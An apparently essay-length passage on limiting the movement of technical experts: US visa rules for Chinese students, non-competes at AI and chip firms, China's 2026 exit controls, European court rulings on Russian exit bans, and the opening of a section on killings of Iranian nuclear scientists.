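Two weeks later President Trump announced a trade deal with China and wrote that Chinese students could keep attending American colleges (Los Angeles Times, *Rubio vowed to revoke Chinese student visas*, 2025). In August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, which angered supporters (Associated Press, 2025). TIME quotes him explaining that weaker colleges would collapse without them.

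A government that treats students as a serious danger in May and as part of a trade deal in June has weakened its claim that excluding them is necessary, because the reversal suggests that the danger was never the only consideration. A judge might take notice of this change.

There is little sign that the mass revocation happened. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* lists no step after the announcement. The government did revoke many visas, but mostly for other reasons. *US State Department revokes 6,000 student visas* (Faguy, 2025) reports that most of the violations behind those revocations were assault, drunk driving, burglary and "support for terrorism". *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026) reports that the total for visas of all kinds had passed 175,000 by August 2026, and that the State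 Department attributed the majority to criminal activity. These figures do not show how many revocations were related to technology.

New visas still fell sharply. *Indian, Chinese student visas cut in half under Trump* (The College Fix, 2026) reports a count by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. By that count, Indians received 22,149 student visas for the 2025–26 school year, 62 percent fewer than in 2024. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) puts the number for Chinese nationals at 40,034, down 34 percent. Visas for Indians fell more even though Washington does not accuse India of sending students to steal military technology, so most of the Chinese decline probably has causes that affect everyone, such as slower processing and a general reluctance to come.

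Pressure for a total ban continues. In July 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna urged Rubio to cancel every Chinese student visa, according to Prokerala's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas*. She cited alleged Chinese interference in American elections, which is unrelated to what students learn in a laboratory. The government also tried to replace open-ended student stays with fixed ones, but a federal judge blocked the rule in September, according to CGTN's *US judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists* (2026). As of late 2026, Proclamation 10043 is still the main American visa rule aimed specifically at keeping technology from China.

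### The security case and the cases behind it

In the proclamation, Trump wrote that China uses some graduate students and researchers as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property", and that those with links to its army are at high risk of being pressured. Officials went further in 2025. *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025) quotes one who told Axios that many students "arrived with one purpose — to steal our intellectual property on Beijing's behalf". In *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students*, Ambrose (2025) quotes Senator Jim Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, saying that each Chinese student, "whether they like it or not, is an agent of the Chinese Communist Party". Risch argues that students are coerced, because the state questions them when they go home and can threaten their families if they stay abroad.

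The danger is real. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018) counted more than 2,500 scientists and engineers whom the Chinese army had sent to foreign universities since 2007, some of whom hid where they worked. In January 2020 US prosecutors charged Ye Yanqing, a former student at Boston University, with concealing her commission as a lieutenant in that army and carrying out tasks for its officers. Ye had already left for China, so no court has tested the charges. A ban on serving military researchers would cover such people if officials could identify them.

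A ban by institution would also have missed other well-known transfers. Liu Ruopeng's first degree was from Zhejiang University, which is not among the eleven. As a doctoral student at Duke University, Liu worked on metamaterials, which bend electromagnetic waves in unusual ways and can help to hide objects from radar. Liu then founded a company in Shenzhen that now makes such materials for Chinese military aircraft. An FBI investigation led to no charges, and Liu denies wrongdoing. Abdul Qadeer Khan had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, but the centrifuge designs he took to Pakistan in the 1970s came from a later job at a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco.

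The most worrying figures come from *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by the intelligence company Strider Technologies. It identified more than 150 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China, where some contributed to hypersonic missiles, warheads and quieter submarines. Congress has since barred Chinese citizens from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia unless they get a waiver. The report is strong evidence for controlling who works at a weapons laboratory, but much weaker evidence for denying visas to master's students.

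### What the critics accept and what they dispute

The best-known critics of visa bans accept some restrictions. Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a national roundtable on research security, told Congress in 2025 that MIT does not take postdoctoral researchers from the Seven Sons. She objected to going beyond such limits, and wrote that broad concerns about Chinese students were "not warranted by the evidence I have seen". She accepted that Beijing could coerce researchers by threatening their families, but knew of no case in which the United States had lost significant scientific information this way.

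The disagreement is therefore narrower than the speeches suggest. Both sides would keep out people from military institutions, but they disagree about everyone else and about who has to produce the evidence. Risch thinks it is enough that China could use any student. Under a proportionality test, the government would have to show that the students it excludes are more likely than others to pass on what they learn. The absence of known cases supports Zuber less than it seems to, because a student who quietly describes a laboratory's methods to an official at home leaves no trace.

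Critics also point to what the United States gains by admitting foreign students. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, describes a "capture effect", in which the country attracts strong students and keeps many of them for their most productive years. The Carnegie Endowment argues that overly broad visa rules are disrupting this. According to The Wire China (2025), US government surveys found that 83 percent of the Chinese nationals who earned science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. An older study found that about 80 percent were still there after ten years.

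If four in five stay, a ban on doctoral students mostly denies talent to the country that imposes it. But these figures are for doctorates, whereas the proclamation mainly affects master's students. Nobody has published a stay rate for graduates of the eleven universities, some of whom have jobs in the arms industry to return to. An official who wanted to test the security case could start with that rate, which the government should be able to calculate from its own visa records.

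### How many harmless people a screen refuses

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people apply for visas and 100 of them would pass on something dangerous. Officials refuse everyone flagged by a screen that catches 80 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other applicants. They stop 80 of the dangerous applicants and let in 20. They also refuse 2,997 harmless applicants, about 37 for each dangerous one they stop.

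The number of harmless people refused for each risk stopped is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*), where *p* is the share of real risks among the people screened, *s* is the share of those risks that the screen catches, and *f* is the share of harmless people it flags. When *p* is small, halving it roughly doubles the result. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Who is screened | Risks among them | Risks stopped | Harmless people refused | Refused per risk stopped |
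|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 2,997 | 37 |
| All 100,000, but the screen wrongly flags only 1 percent | 100 | 80 | 999 | 12 |
| All 100,000, with fewer risks than officials think | 10 | 8 | 3,000 | 375 |
| The 10,000 applying for the most sensitive research | 80 | 64 | 298 | 5 |
| 10,000 people in a badly chosen field | 10 | 8 | 300 | 37 |
| No screen: refuse all 10,000 from suspect universities | 50 | 50 | 9,950 | 199 |
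| No screen: refuse everyone | 100 | 100 | 99,900 | 999 |

Narrower screening helps a great deal when the smaller group contains most of the people who pose a risk. It then stops 64 of them instead of 80, but refuses about 2,700 fewer harmless applicants. If officials choose the group badly, they refuse fewer people of both kinds and the ratio of risky to harmless applicants refused is as poor as before, so a shorter list is not necessarily a better one.

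The row on suspect universities is the closest to Proclamation 10043. Its assumptions, that a tenth of applicants and half of all the risks come from those universities, are generous to the policy. Refusing every applicant from them still turns away about five times as many harmless people per risk stopped as assessing every applicant individually. It would be much better to treat the university as a reason to examine someone more closely than as grounds for refusal.

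Whether 37 refusals per risk are too many depends on the harm that one risk could do. Many governments would accept that number if each of the 80 would have shortened a missile programme by a year. Even five refusals per risk would be too many if most of the 80 would have taken home knowledge that their colleagues could find in a journal. The table's figures also rest on the assumption that a refusal denies the knowledge. If half of the 80 learn the same thing in Canada, 75 harmless people are refused for each risk who is actually denied it.

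### Where the students and researchers went

Some researchers have measured what happened after relations between the two countries soured. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used CVs and publication records in a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how an affected group changed over time with how a similar, less affected group did. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter one became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. (ITIF (2024), a technology think tank, summarises the fall in enrolment as about 3.7 percent, possibly the same change in percentage points.)

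Those years came before Proclamation 10043, so the study measures the effect of tension, not of the ban. It suggests that many students stayed away before any rule barred them.

Between the 2018–19 and 2025–26 academic years, the number of Chinese undergraduates at American universities, whom the proclamation exempts, fell by half, from about 148,900 to 74,594, while the number of Chinese graduate students, whom it targets, fell by about 12 percent, from about 129,400 to 114,043. The earlier figures are from the CSET count and the later ones from Childs (2026), *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*. The pandemic, cost and better universities at home must explain much of the undergraduate decline. The proclamation clearly did not cause most of the overall fall, but it may still have lowered graduate numbers, since China was producing more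 graduates every year and enrolment might otherwise have grown.

Effects on research are easier to see among scientists already in the country. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that came to include many academics accused of hiding ties to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports a survey of about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese origin, in which some 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Junior researchers and holders of federal grants were especially likely to consider leaving. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and those who considered leaving may not have left. But Flynn and colleagues measured publications instead of opinions, and found that the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States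 fell by 2 to 6 percent as hostility increased.

*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) counted papers with authors in both countries from 2016 to 2021. The number of these papers fell towards the end of the period, as did the number of authors with posts in both countries. The study attributes most of the drop to fewer Chinese and Chinese-American scholars working with colleagues in China, but says this needs more research. The pandemic makes the cause hard to establish, because student visas for Chinese applicants fell in 2020 to about a tenth of their earlier level.

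Technology denial should be judged by whether China lost anything. Aghion and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative to those who had worked with Europeans. The quality of the first group's papers declined relative to the second's, most of all among top researchers and in fields that Americans dominate. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American work less but published as much as before. Together, the studies suggest a modest loss of quality at the top of Chinese science. Neither study measured military research or shows whether the loss delayed any weapon.

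Many of those who stay away from the United States study elsewhere. Semafor reports that visa fears are leading more Chinese students to choose Britain, and that Beijing is trying harder to bring students home for their doctorates. British officials screen many of the same people, so a student with a military background may gain little by switching. Other students can get similar training in London or Shanghai, so they lose little, and the United States no longer has the chance to keep them.

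The decline continued in autumn 2026. UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports that 809 American institutions surveyed had 15 percent fewer new foreign students than a year earlier. Ninety-five percent of the institutions thought students would look at other countries if the government limited Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in the United States for one to three years. In October the government proposed to charge universities $70,000 for each student's first application to the programme, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The charge would be worse than doing nothing as a way to deny technology, because it would push people out just after American laboratories had trained them.

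## Judging limits after a job ends and bans on leaving the country

Visa refusals keep out people who might acquire sensitive knowledge, whereas limits on later work and exit bans apply to people who already have it, most of them citizens of the state imposing the restriction. The government's case is stronger here because it does not have to guess what a student will learn. But the people restricted also have stronger rights than foreign applicants and often more to lose, because a specialist barred from their field for two years has little else to offer an employer.

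Limits on the work a scientist can do after a job ends affect the right to earn a living by freely chosen work. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects this right, but a state may limit it for the general welfare. A ban on leaving the country restricts freedom of movement, so it has to pass stricter tests.

### Non-competes and paid leave at AI companies

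A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. Employers use these clauses for commercial reasons, and the clauses block moves to competitors at home as well as abroad. They are still a useful model for governments because courts have long experience deciding which ones are fair.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce noncompete clauses. Since 2024, workers there can sue an employer who tries to enforce one signed in another state. Companies have to rely on high pay and trade secret law instead. In 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left Elon Musk's company xAI and accepted a job at OpenAI, from working on generative AI there until xAI could confirm that he had deleted its files. Such an order does little to restrict an engineer who takes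 no files and uses only the experience gained at a former employer.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer's legitimate interests require. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, used six-month non-competes for some AI researchers and up to a year for senior ones, and paid them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him in despair every week about how to get out. A paid year off, welcome in many jobs, can set an AI researcher back because much of what a researcher knows may be out of date by the end of it.

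China's labour law also allows non-competes, but only for managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and for no more than two years. The employer must pay monthly compensation. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, courts generally award 30 percent of the person's former average pay, so an engineer who earned 100,000 yuan a month would get 720,000 yuan over two years. An engineer whose employer fails to pay for three months can ask a court to end the restriction.

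The duty to pay also limits how many people an employer restricts. A company that has to pay everyone it restricts will probably leave out those who know little and release the rest once their knowledge is out of date. A government that can restrict people without paying them doesn't have this incentive.

Clauses that restrict where people can work after leaving a job harm others, even when those people are paid to accept them. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Boston partly because Californian engineers could change jobs freely and spread what they knew. This is hard to prove because the two regions differed in many other ways, but a country that restricts its own experts to slow a rival should expect to slow itself too.

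### The US rule on chipmaking in China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted people as well as chips and the machines that make them. *US persons*, mainly citizens, green card holders and American companies, now need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. For processors, "advanced" means roughly the 14-nanometre generation and later. "Support" includes servicing a machine or arranging a shipment, but not clerical work. The rule applies wherever the person lives, so an American engineer in Shanghai needs a licence. Officials will normally refuse one for a Chinese-owned plant.

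The rule has no end date, and nobody compensates the people it affects. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Unlike a non-compete, the rule applies regardless of what someone learned in an earlier job.

American equipment makers began pulling staff out of Chinese plants within days. In 2023 the department exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies. One of them was Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley. AMEC's annual report for 2024 lists him as a Chinese citizen.

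Yin's case shows the weakness of selecting people by passport, because changing citizenship removes the restriction while the person's skill stays where it was. A Korean engineer with the same experience never needed a licence. The rule probably achieved more by withdrawing whole service teams, who knew particular American machines and were hard to replace quickly. It is much milder than an exit ban because it leaves people free to travel, see their families and take any other job.

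### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan requires approval only for trips to mainland China. The rule applies to people who work on what the government calls national core key technologies with public funding above a set level, and it continues for three years after they leave the job. The first list of these technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including processes for chips of 14 nanometres and below. Passing core technology to the mainland is punishable by five to twelve years in prison.

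Private employers in Taiwan can add a non-compete of up to two years if they pay at least half of the person's former wage. In the best-known dispute, the chipmaker TSMC sued Liang Mong-song, who had left the company in 2009, taught at a university in South Korea and joined Samsung in 2011, after his two-year non-compete ran out. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that kept Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year, to protect TSMC's secrets. In 2017 he became joint head of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which began mass production of 14-nanometre chips two years later.

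It is hard to know how much of SMIC's progress was due to Liang, but his case is among the best evidence that one person's move can help a rival. It also shows how little a limit on later work can do to prevent this. The restrictions on Liang lasted a few years in total, and he still had most of his expertise when they ended.

South Korea relies on agreements between companies and their staff. A 2022 law on strategic industries lets a company agree with designated specialists that they will not join a foreign competitor for a set period. Judges decide whether an agreement is reasonable, considering its length and whether the company paid for it. In early 2024 a court in Seoul ordered a former researcher at the memory maker SK hynix to stop working for the American company Micron or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. The researcher had signed a two-year agreement and left in July 2022,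 so only about five months of it remained when the court issued the order. Leaking a national core technology abroad is a crime with a minimum sentence of three years.

| Rule | Duration | Pay | Scope | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind non-competes, as reported | Six months to a year | Salary continues | Work for competitors | Court order and damages |
| Chinese non-competes | Up to two years | Usually at least 30 percent | Work for competitors | Damages set in the contract |
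| US-persons rule | No end date | None | Support for advanced chipmaking in China | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million |
| Taiwan's travel permit | The job and three years after it | None | Visits to mainland China | Fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000) |
| Taiwanese non-competes | Up to two years | At least half of former wages | Work for competitors | Court order and damages |
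| South Korean agreements | As agreed, often one or two years | Varies, and courts take it into account | Work for foreign competitors | Court order, sometimes with a daily payment |

Western governments mostly let AI researchers in private companies go where they like. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that these governments should not copy China's controls. It suggests that when the public has paid for someone's training, the state could reasonably ask for a cooling-off period, repayment, or reports on later jobs. Limiting these obligations to publicly funded training is sensible, but it would leave out many of the most important people in AI, who learned their skills on private companies' computers.

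### What China has published and what newspapers report

China's exit controls are harder to judge, because much of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials and employees.

| Date | Measure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Officials warn AI leaders not to visit the United States | Press report |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | Press report |
| Spring 2026 | Authorities stop the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving | Press reports |
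| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private firms need approval for foreign trips | Anonymous sources |
| July 2026 | New rules cover sending technical staff abroad | Published law |
| September 2026 | Exit and Entry Provisions take effect | Published law |
| September 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval too | Anonymous sources |
| October 2026 | Ministries propose export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |

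China's first step was only to warn AI executives about travel to the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang feared that AI experts might reveal China's progress, or that the United States might detain them as leverage. The second fear had some basis, since Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at American request in 2018. A warning lets the person weigh the danger and decide, so it raises few problems under the proportionality test.

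The Next Web reports that employers who collected staff passports justified it by saying that staff might have access to state or commercial secrets, and presented it sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. (The article dates the first case both to "earlier this year", meaning 2026, and to shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model, which appeared in January 2025.) This ambiguity leaves the employee with no decision to challenge, because the company can say that it is following guidance and the government can say that the company acted on its own.

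Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that government agencies had begun to require approval before foreign trips. Reuters could not immediately verify this (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026), but it is plausible because China has long restricted academics and managers of state companies in the same way. Business Today (2026) adds that officials choose people by their importance to national technology priorities rather than by job title, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, found the criteria unclear. An engineer therefore cannot reliably tell in advance whether a promotion will lead to travel restrictions.

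In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that close relatives of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. InternetUA relays that officials plan to add more people over time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), summarising the same report, says that this is not a total ban and that nobody outside the government knows whether it covers every restricted person's family. A spouse who knows nothing about chips cannot leak chip technology, so the rule is probably meant to ensure that the expert comes back. That uses the family as security, which is very hard to defend.

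### The published rules

The first of the two published laws, China's regulation on outbound investment, has been in force since 1 July 2026. If China bans a technology from export, investors may not transfer it by sending technical staff abroad, organising work there, giving technical guidance across borders or training people overseas (Article 13, translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*). They need authorisation if the technology is restricted rather than banned. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, note that most of the disguised exports common in foreign investment use these methods.

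Article 13 is better designed than a travel ban because it targets the transfer itself. It applies equally to an engineer who explains a controlled process in Singapore and to one who explains it by video from Hangzhou, and it leaves both free to travel. Like the American deemed export rule, it treats teaching as a form of export. Its burden falls mainly on the investor, who can be a company or a resident of China. According to Xie and colleagues, the regulation's penalties include fines of up to 10 percent of the investment and, for the managers responsible, up to 100,000 yuan.

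The second law is the Exit and Entry Provisions, in force since 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation. Article 4 creates three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

1. After a short detention for document fraud or for crossing the border illegally, the ban can last six months to three years.
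2. After unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests, it can also last six months to three years, counted from the person's return.
3. After a violation of the rules on export control or technology trade that may endanger industrial or technological security, the commerce ministry and other national authorities can impose a ban, and the text sets no time limit.

Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, also points out the missing time limit. It is odd that someone who endangered national security abroad faces a ban of at most three years under this article, while an engineer who sent out a controlled file could in principle be banned for life. The drafters may have wanted a ban to last as long as the technology is sensitive, but they could have achieved that with a one-year ban that officials must justify again each year.

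Under Article 6, the authority must tell the person in writing about the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to seek redress. This would satisfy much of the Human Rights Committee's demand for reasons, but the authority may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban that protects sensitive technology will nearly always involve national security, so the authority could easily withhold notice in most of these cases. Someone who never receives a notice may learn of the ban at the airport and have nothing to appeal against.

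Lawyers disagree about the third ground. Song and Guan (2026), also of Han Kun, conclude that it requires an actual violation, and that nobody may lose the right to leave solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export control information, thinks the article gives a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security is at risk, even without a violation. Song and Guan have the better reading of the text. But they also note that Article 12 of the main exit law, in force since 2013, already provided a basis for exit bans. Article 12 lets national authorities stop anyone who might endanger national security or interests, even without a violation. The new rule's safeguard therefore protects an engineer only if officials choose to use that rule rather than Article 12.

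The founders of Manus could not have benefited from it. Manus is an AI company with Chinese roots and a base in Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. According to press reports that CISTEC cites, the Chinese authorities barred its chief executive from leaving China in March 2026, half a year before the Provisions took effect.

China's internet regulator has tried to reassure the public that the rules target illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report. That is probably true of most travellers, but AI engineers may have more reason to worry. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that two ministries proposed in October to add 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents,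 to the list of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. Each addition would increase the number of ordinary work conversations that could count as violations and justify a ban on leaving.

The same article reports that DeepSeek and the AI company MiniMax have obtained permission to release models openly and license them abroad. DeepSeek's model files may therefore leave China more easily than some of its engineers can. This makes sense only if the government wants to keep the tacit knowledge needed to build the next model, rather than any secret about the last one.

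### Russia's ban on former defence workers

The European Court of Human Rights has examined exit bans on people who knew secret information in three cases, all against Russia. Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention protects the right to leave a country, in almost the same words as the UN treaty. Under two Russian laws of the 1990s, someone who had worked with top-secret information could lose the right to travel abroad for up to five years after last seeing it, and a commission could extend this to ten.

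*Bartik v. Russia* (2006) concerned Arkadiy Bartik, an engineer who had worked since 1977 for a company that developed rockets and space equipment. He resigned in August 1996 and handed back his secret papers. A few months later his father fell ill in Germany. The authorities refused Bartik a passport until 2001. By then he had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years.

The Court accepted that the ban had a legal basis and that national security was a permitted aim, but found that the ban was not a suitable way to protect it. The judges explained that when Soviet officials designed such bans, they also censored letters and prohibited unsupervised contact with foreigners, so keeping someone at home kept the secret there. By 1997 those other controls had gone, and a ban on private trips no longer prevented a person from passing on information.

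The judges relied partly on a sentence in the Human Rights Committee's 1999 comment, which says a ban would fail the test if, for example, it stopped someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'". The word "merely" means the Committee did not rule out every exit ban on people who know secrets. It required a further reason connected to the particular person and trip, but did not say what that reason might be.

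In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the government argued that the case differed from Bartik's. Sergey Soltysyak was a military officer who had worked with information on rocket launches at the Baikonur site, and he had accepted a travel restriction in his contract. The Court still found a violation. It noted that Russia was by then the only member of the Council of Europe with such a ban on private travel, and so needed an especially strong justification. *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018) applied the same reasoning to ten more people, including a designer of air defence weapons and several former officers of the security service.

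Russia argued that these people had consented, because they had signed employment contracts that allowed the restriction and nobody had forced them to take secret work. The Court replied that the contracts were standard forms that staff could not change, and that they needed clearance to keep their jobs. More importantly, it held in *Berkovich* that even valid consent would not justify a measure that had no connection to its aim.

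The government also pointed to extra pay, which in Soltysyak's case was 20 percent. The Court treated this as a reward for handling secrets while in the job. The extra pay ended with the job, just when the travel ban began to matter, so it did not compensate for the ban. This reasoning does not rule out an arrangement in which the state pays people during the restriction.

Russia's remaining argument was that it could not protect people with secret knowledge abroad, where foreign intelligence services or terrorists might abduct them. In *Soltysyak* the judges called this "mere conjecture", because nobody had assessed the risk to Soltysyak. In *Berkovich* they found it disingenuous. The employer of Gennadiy Berkovich, the weapons designer, had sent him to France, China and Greece while his knowledge was fresh, and other applicants had gone on holiday abroad with permission. The government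 could not explain why only private travel after the job ended was too dangerous.

Igor Boldyrev, a former soldier, suffered the worst harm. During his service he had visited his elderly parents in Estonia more than ten times. After he left the army, the authorities refused him a passport, so he could not go to his mother's funeral in 2009. A Moscow court had held that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". The European judges held that a ban must be justified at the start and remain justified as circumstances change, which an automatic five-year period cannot guarantee.

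These rulings helped the applicants very little. The judgment in Bartik's favour came more than five years after his ban had expired, and awarded him €3,000 in damages. Russia had promised to abolish such bans when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996, but by 2018 it had not changed the law. It left the Convention in 2022, and Russians cannot complain to the Court about anything that has happened since.

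The reasoning still applies to other governments. Berkovich's employer kept his passport and refused to return it when he left the job. The Court treats any measure that denies people the use of their travel document as an interference with the right to leave a country, so a European government that got AI companies to collect passports would have to justify the practice in the same way.

### Someone who leaves to work for a rival

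A restriction is harder to judge when a researcher resigns to lead a rival country's project than it was in these three cases. Nobody disputed that Bartik wanted to visit his sick father, and the Court reasoned about information that he could have sent by letter or telephone. When a researcher joins a rival project, the government fears that they will pass on tacit knowledge over years of work with new colleagues, rather than hand over a document.

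The rulings do not decide this case. In all three, the Court's main objection was that the ban had no link to its aim. Here the link exists, at least if the skill is rare and hard to teach at a distance. The Court also limited its findings to private travel. In 2011 it mentioned that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine restricted the emigration of people with secret knowledge but let them take private trips, and it neither approved nor condemned this.

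A government should not infer too much from that silence. The Human Rights Committee holds that the freedom to leave covers permanent emigration and may not depend on the purpose of the journey. A researcher who moves abroad to work therefore has the same right to leave as one who goes for a weekend, though the evidence the state can offer for restricting that right differs.

Other parts of the reasoning apply in full. Officials would have to assess the individual, look for a milder measure and keep checking whether the ban was still needed. A law that stopped every AI researcher from leaving because some might join a rival would fail for the same reason as the Russian law.

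Suppose a researcher who leads the training of large models at a state-funded laboratory accepts a job with a hostile government's AI programme, and officials have a copy of the contract. An obvious milder measure than an exit ban is to prohibit that job but leave the researcher free to travel. The government would argue that it cannot enforce a job ban on someone who has already left. This is its best argument, but it is incomplete, because people with a house, a pension or parents at home have good reason to obey, and the American chip rule immediately affected people living in China. For someone with no remaining ties, a short exit ban may be the only measure that works.

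Even under that ban, the researcher could advise the new employer by video, which transfers some of the skill, and could leave as soon as the ban ended. Liang's career suggests that a determined employer will wait. The ban should therefore last only as long as a delay is useful, and should still allow a supervised trip to a parent's funeral.

A broad system of bans could also make the problem worse. Bloomberg's reporting, as InternetUA relays it, suggests that China's controls may lead ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying for good and leaving. Those who leave at 25 take less know-how with them, but the country loses what they would have learned and built later. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

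### Applying the checklist

China is not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the comparison measures how good China's policy is, not whether it is legal.

| Question | Paid non-compete | Taiwan's travel permit | China's Article 4, third ground | China's reported approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the law public and precise? | Yes, and the person has the contract | Mostly, as the list of technologies is public | Public, but "may endanger" is broad | No |
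| Is the aim permitted? | Usually commercial, which would not justify an exit ban | Yes | Only in part | Unclear |
| Can it work? | While the skill stays rare | Against jobs on the mainland, but not calls or jobs elsewhere | Against job moves, hardly against leaks | The same, but it may drive people out early |
| Is there a milder way? | Naming a few competitors | Reporting trips instead of asking permission | Punishing the illegal export itself | Prohibiting particular jobs |
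| What does it cost the person? | Idle time | One destination | Every foreign trip, with no end date | Every unapproved trip, sometimes the family's too |
| Does it discriminate by origin? | No | No | No, though it covers only citizens | Not by origin, but relatives suffer for a family tie |
| Can the person get reasons and a review? | Yes, in court | Yes | Only if the authority gives notice | Apparently not |

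The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) lists protecting "development interests" among the purposes of China's Provisions, and Article 4 refers to industrial security. Commercial advantage does not justify an exit ban. A ban on someone who took a better recommendation algorithm to Singapore would therefore fail the test of aim, while a ban on someone who exported missile guidance software would pass it.

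Taiwan's permit does better than one might expect of a rule without compensation. It leaves nearly every country open, and it applies to people because they did publicly funded work. Three years is long for AI but reasonable for chipmaking, where a factory process stays in use for many years. The permit's weakness is that people can still take Liang's route, through a job in a third country.

### Terms that make a limit easier to defend

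A government or employer that wants a restriction to survive in court, and to be fair to the person, should include the following terms.

1. The restriction is short and ends on a fixed date, which depends on how long the knowledge is likely to stay rare. For a leading AI researcher this probably means six months to a year. An extension needs a new decision with new evidence.
2. The person receives full pay for the whole period, from whoever benefits from the restriction. A bonus during the earlier job does not count.
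3. It applies to a named individual because of what that person knows and plans to do. It prohibits particular jobs first, and departure only if there is evidence that a job ban would fail. It never extends to relatives.
4. The person gets written reasons before the restriction starts. If some facts must stay secret, a judge sees them, and the person at least learns which job or technology is at issue.
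5. An independent court can lift the restriction within weeks. Bartik's victory, five years after his ban had ended, is what a drafter should try to avoid.
6. A duty officer can approve urgent family trips within a day or two.

Paying the people who are restricted also helps keep the list short. Suppose they each earn $1 million a year and the restriction lasts six months. Restricting the 31 researchers who worked on every DeepSeek paper in the Hoover Institution's study would cost about $16 million, which a government could easily afford if the delay were worth having. Restricting 3,000 people across the industry would cost $1.5 billion, and a finance ministry would want each restriction justified by what the person knows.

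## Judging the killing of weapons scientists

States used to kill a rival's weapons scientists in secret, but since 2025 Israel has claimed such killings openly. Nearly all the recent cases are in Iran.

### The record in Iran

| Date | Who died | How | Who claimed or denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hosseinpour | Gas poisoning, according to Iranian reports | Nobody claimed it, and Iranian media rejected reports of Israeli involvement |
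| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | A bomb on a parked motorcycle | Iran blamed Israel and the United States, which denied it |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | A bomb fixed to his car | Iran blamed Israel and Western governments, and nobody claimed it |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Gunmen outside his home | Iran blamed Israel and the United States, and nobody claimed it |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | A bomb fixed to his car, which also killed the driver | Iran blamed Israel and the United States, which denied it |
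| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | A remote-controlled machine gun | Iran blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied it |
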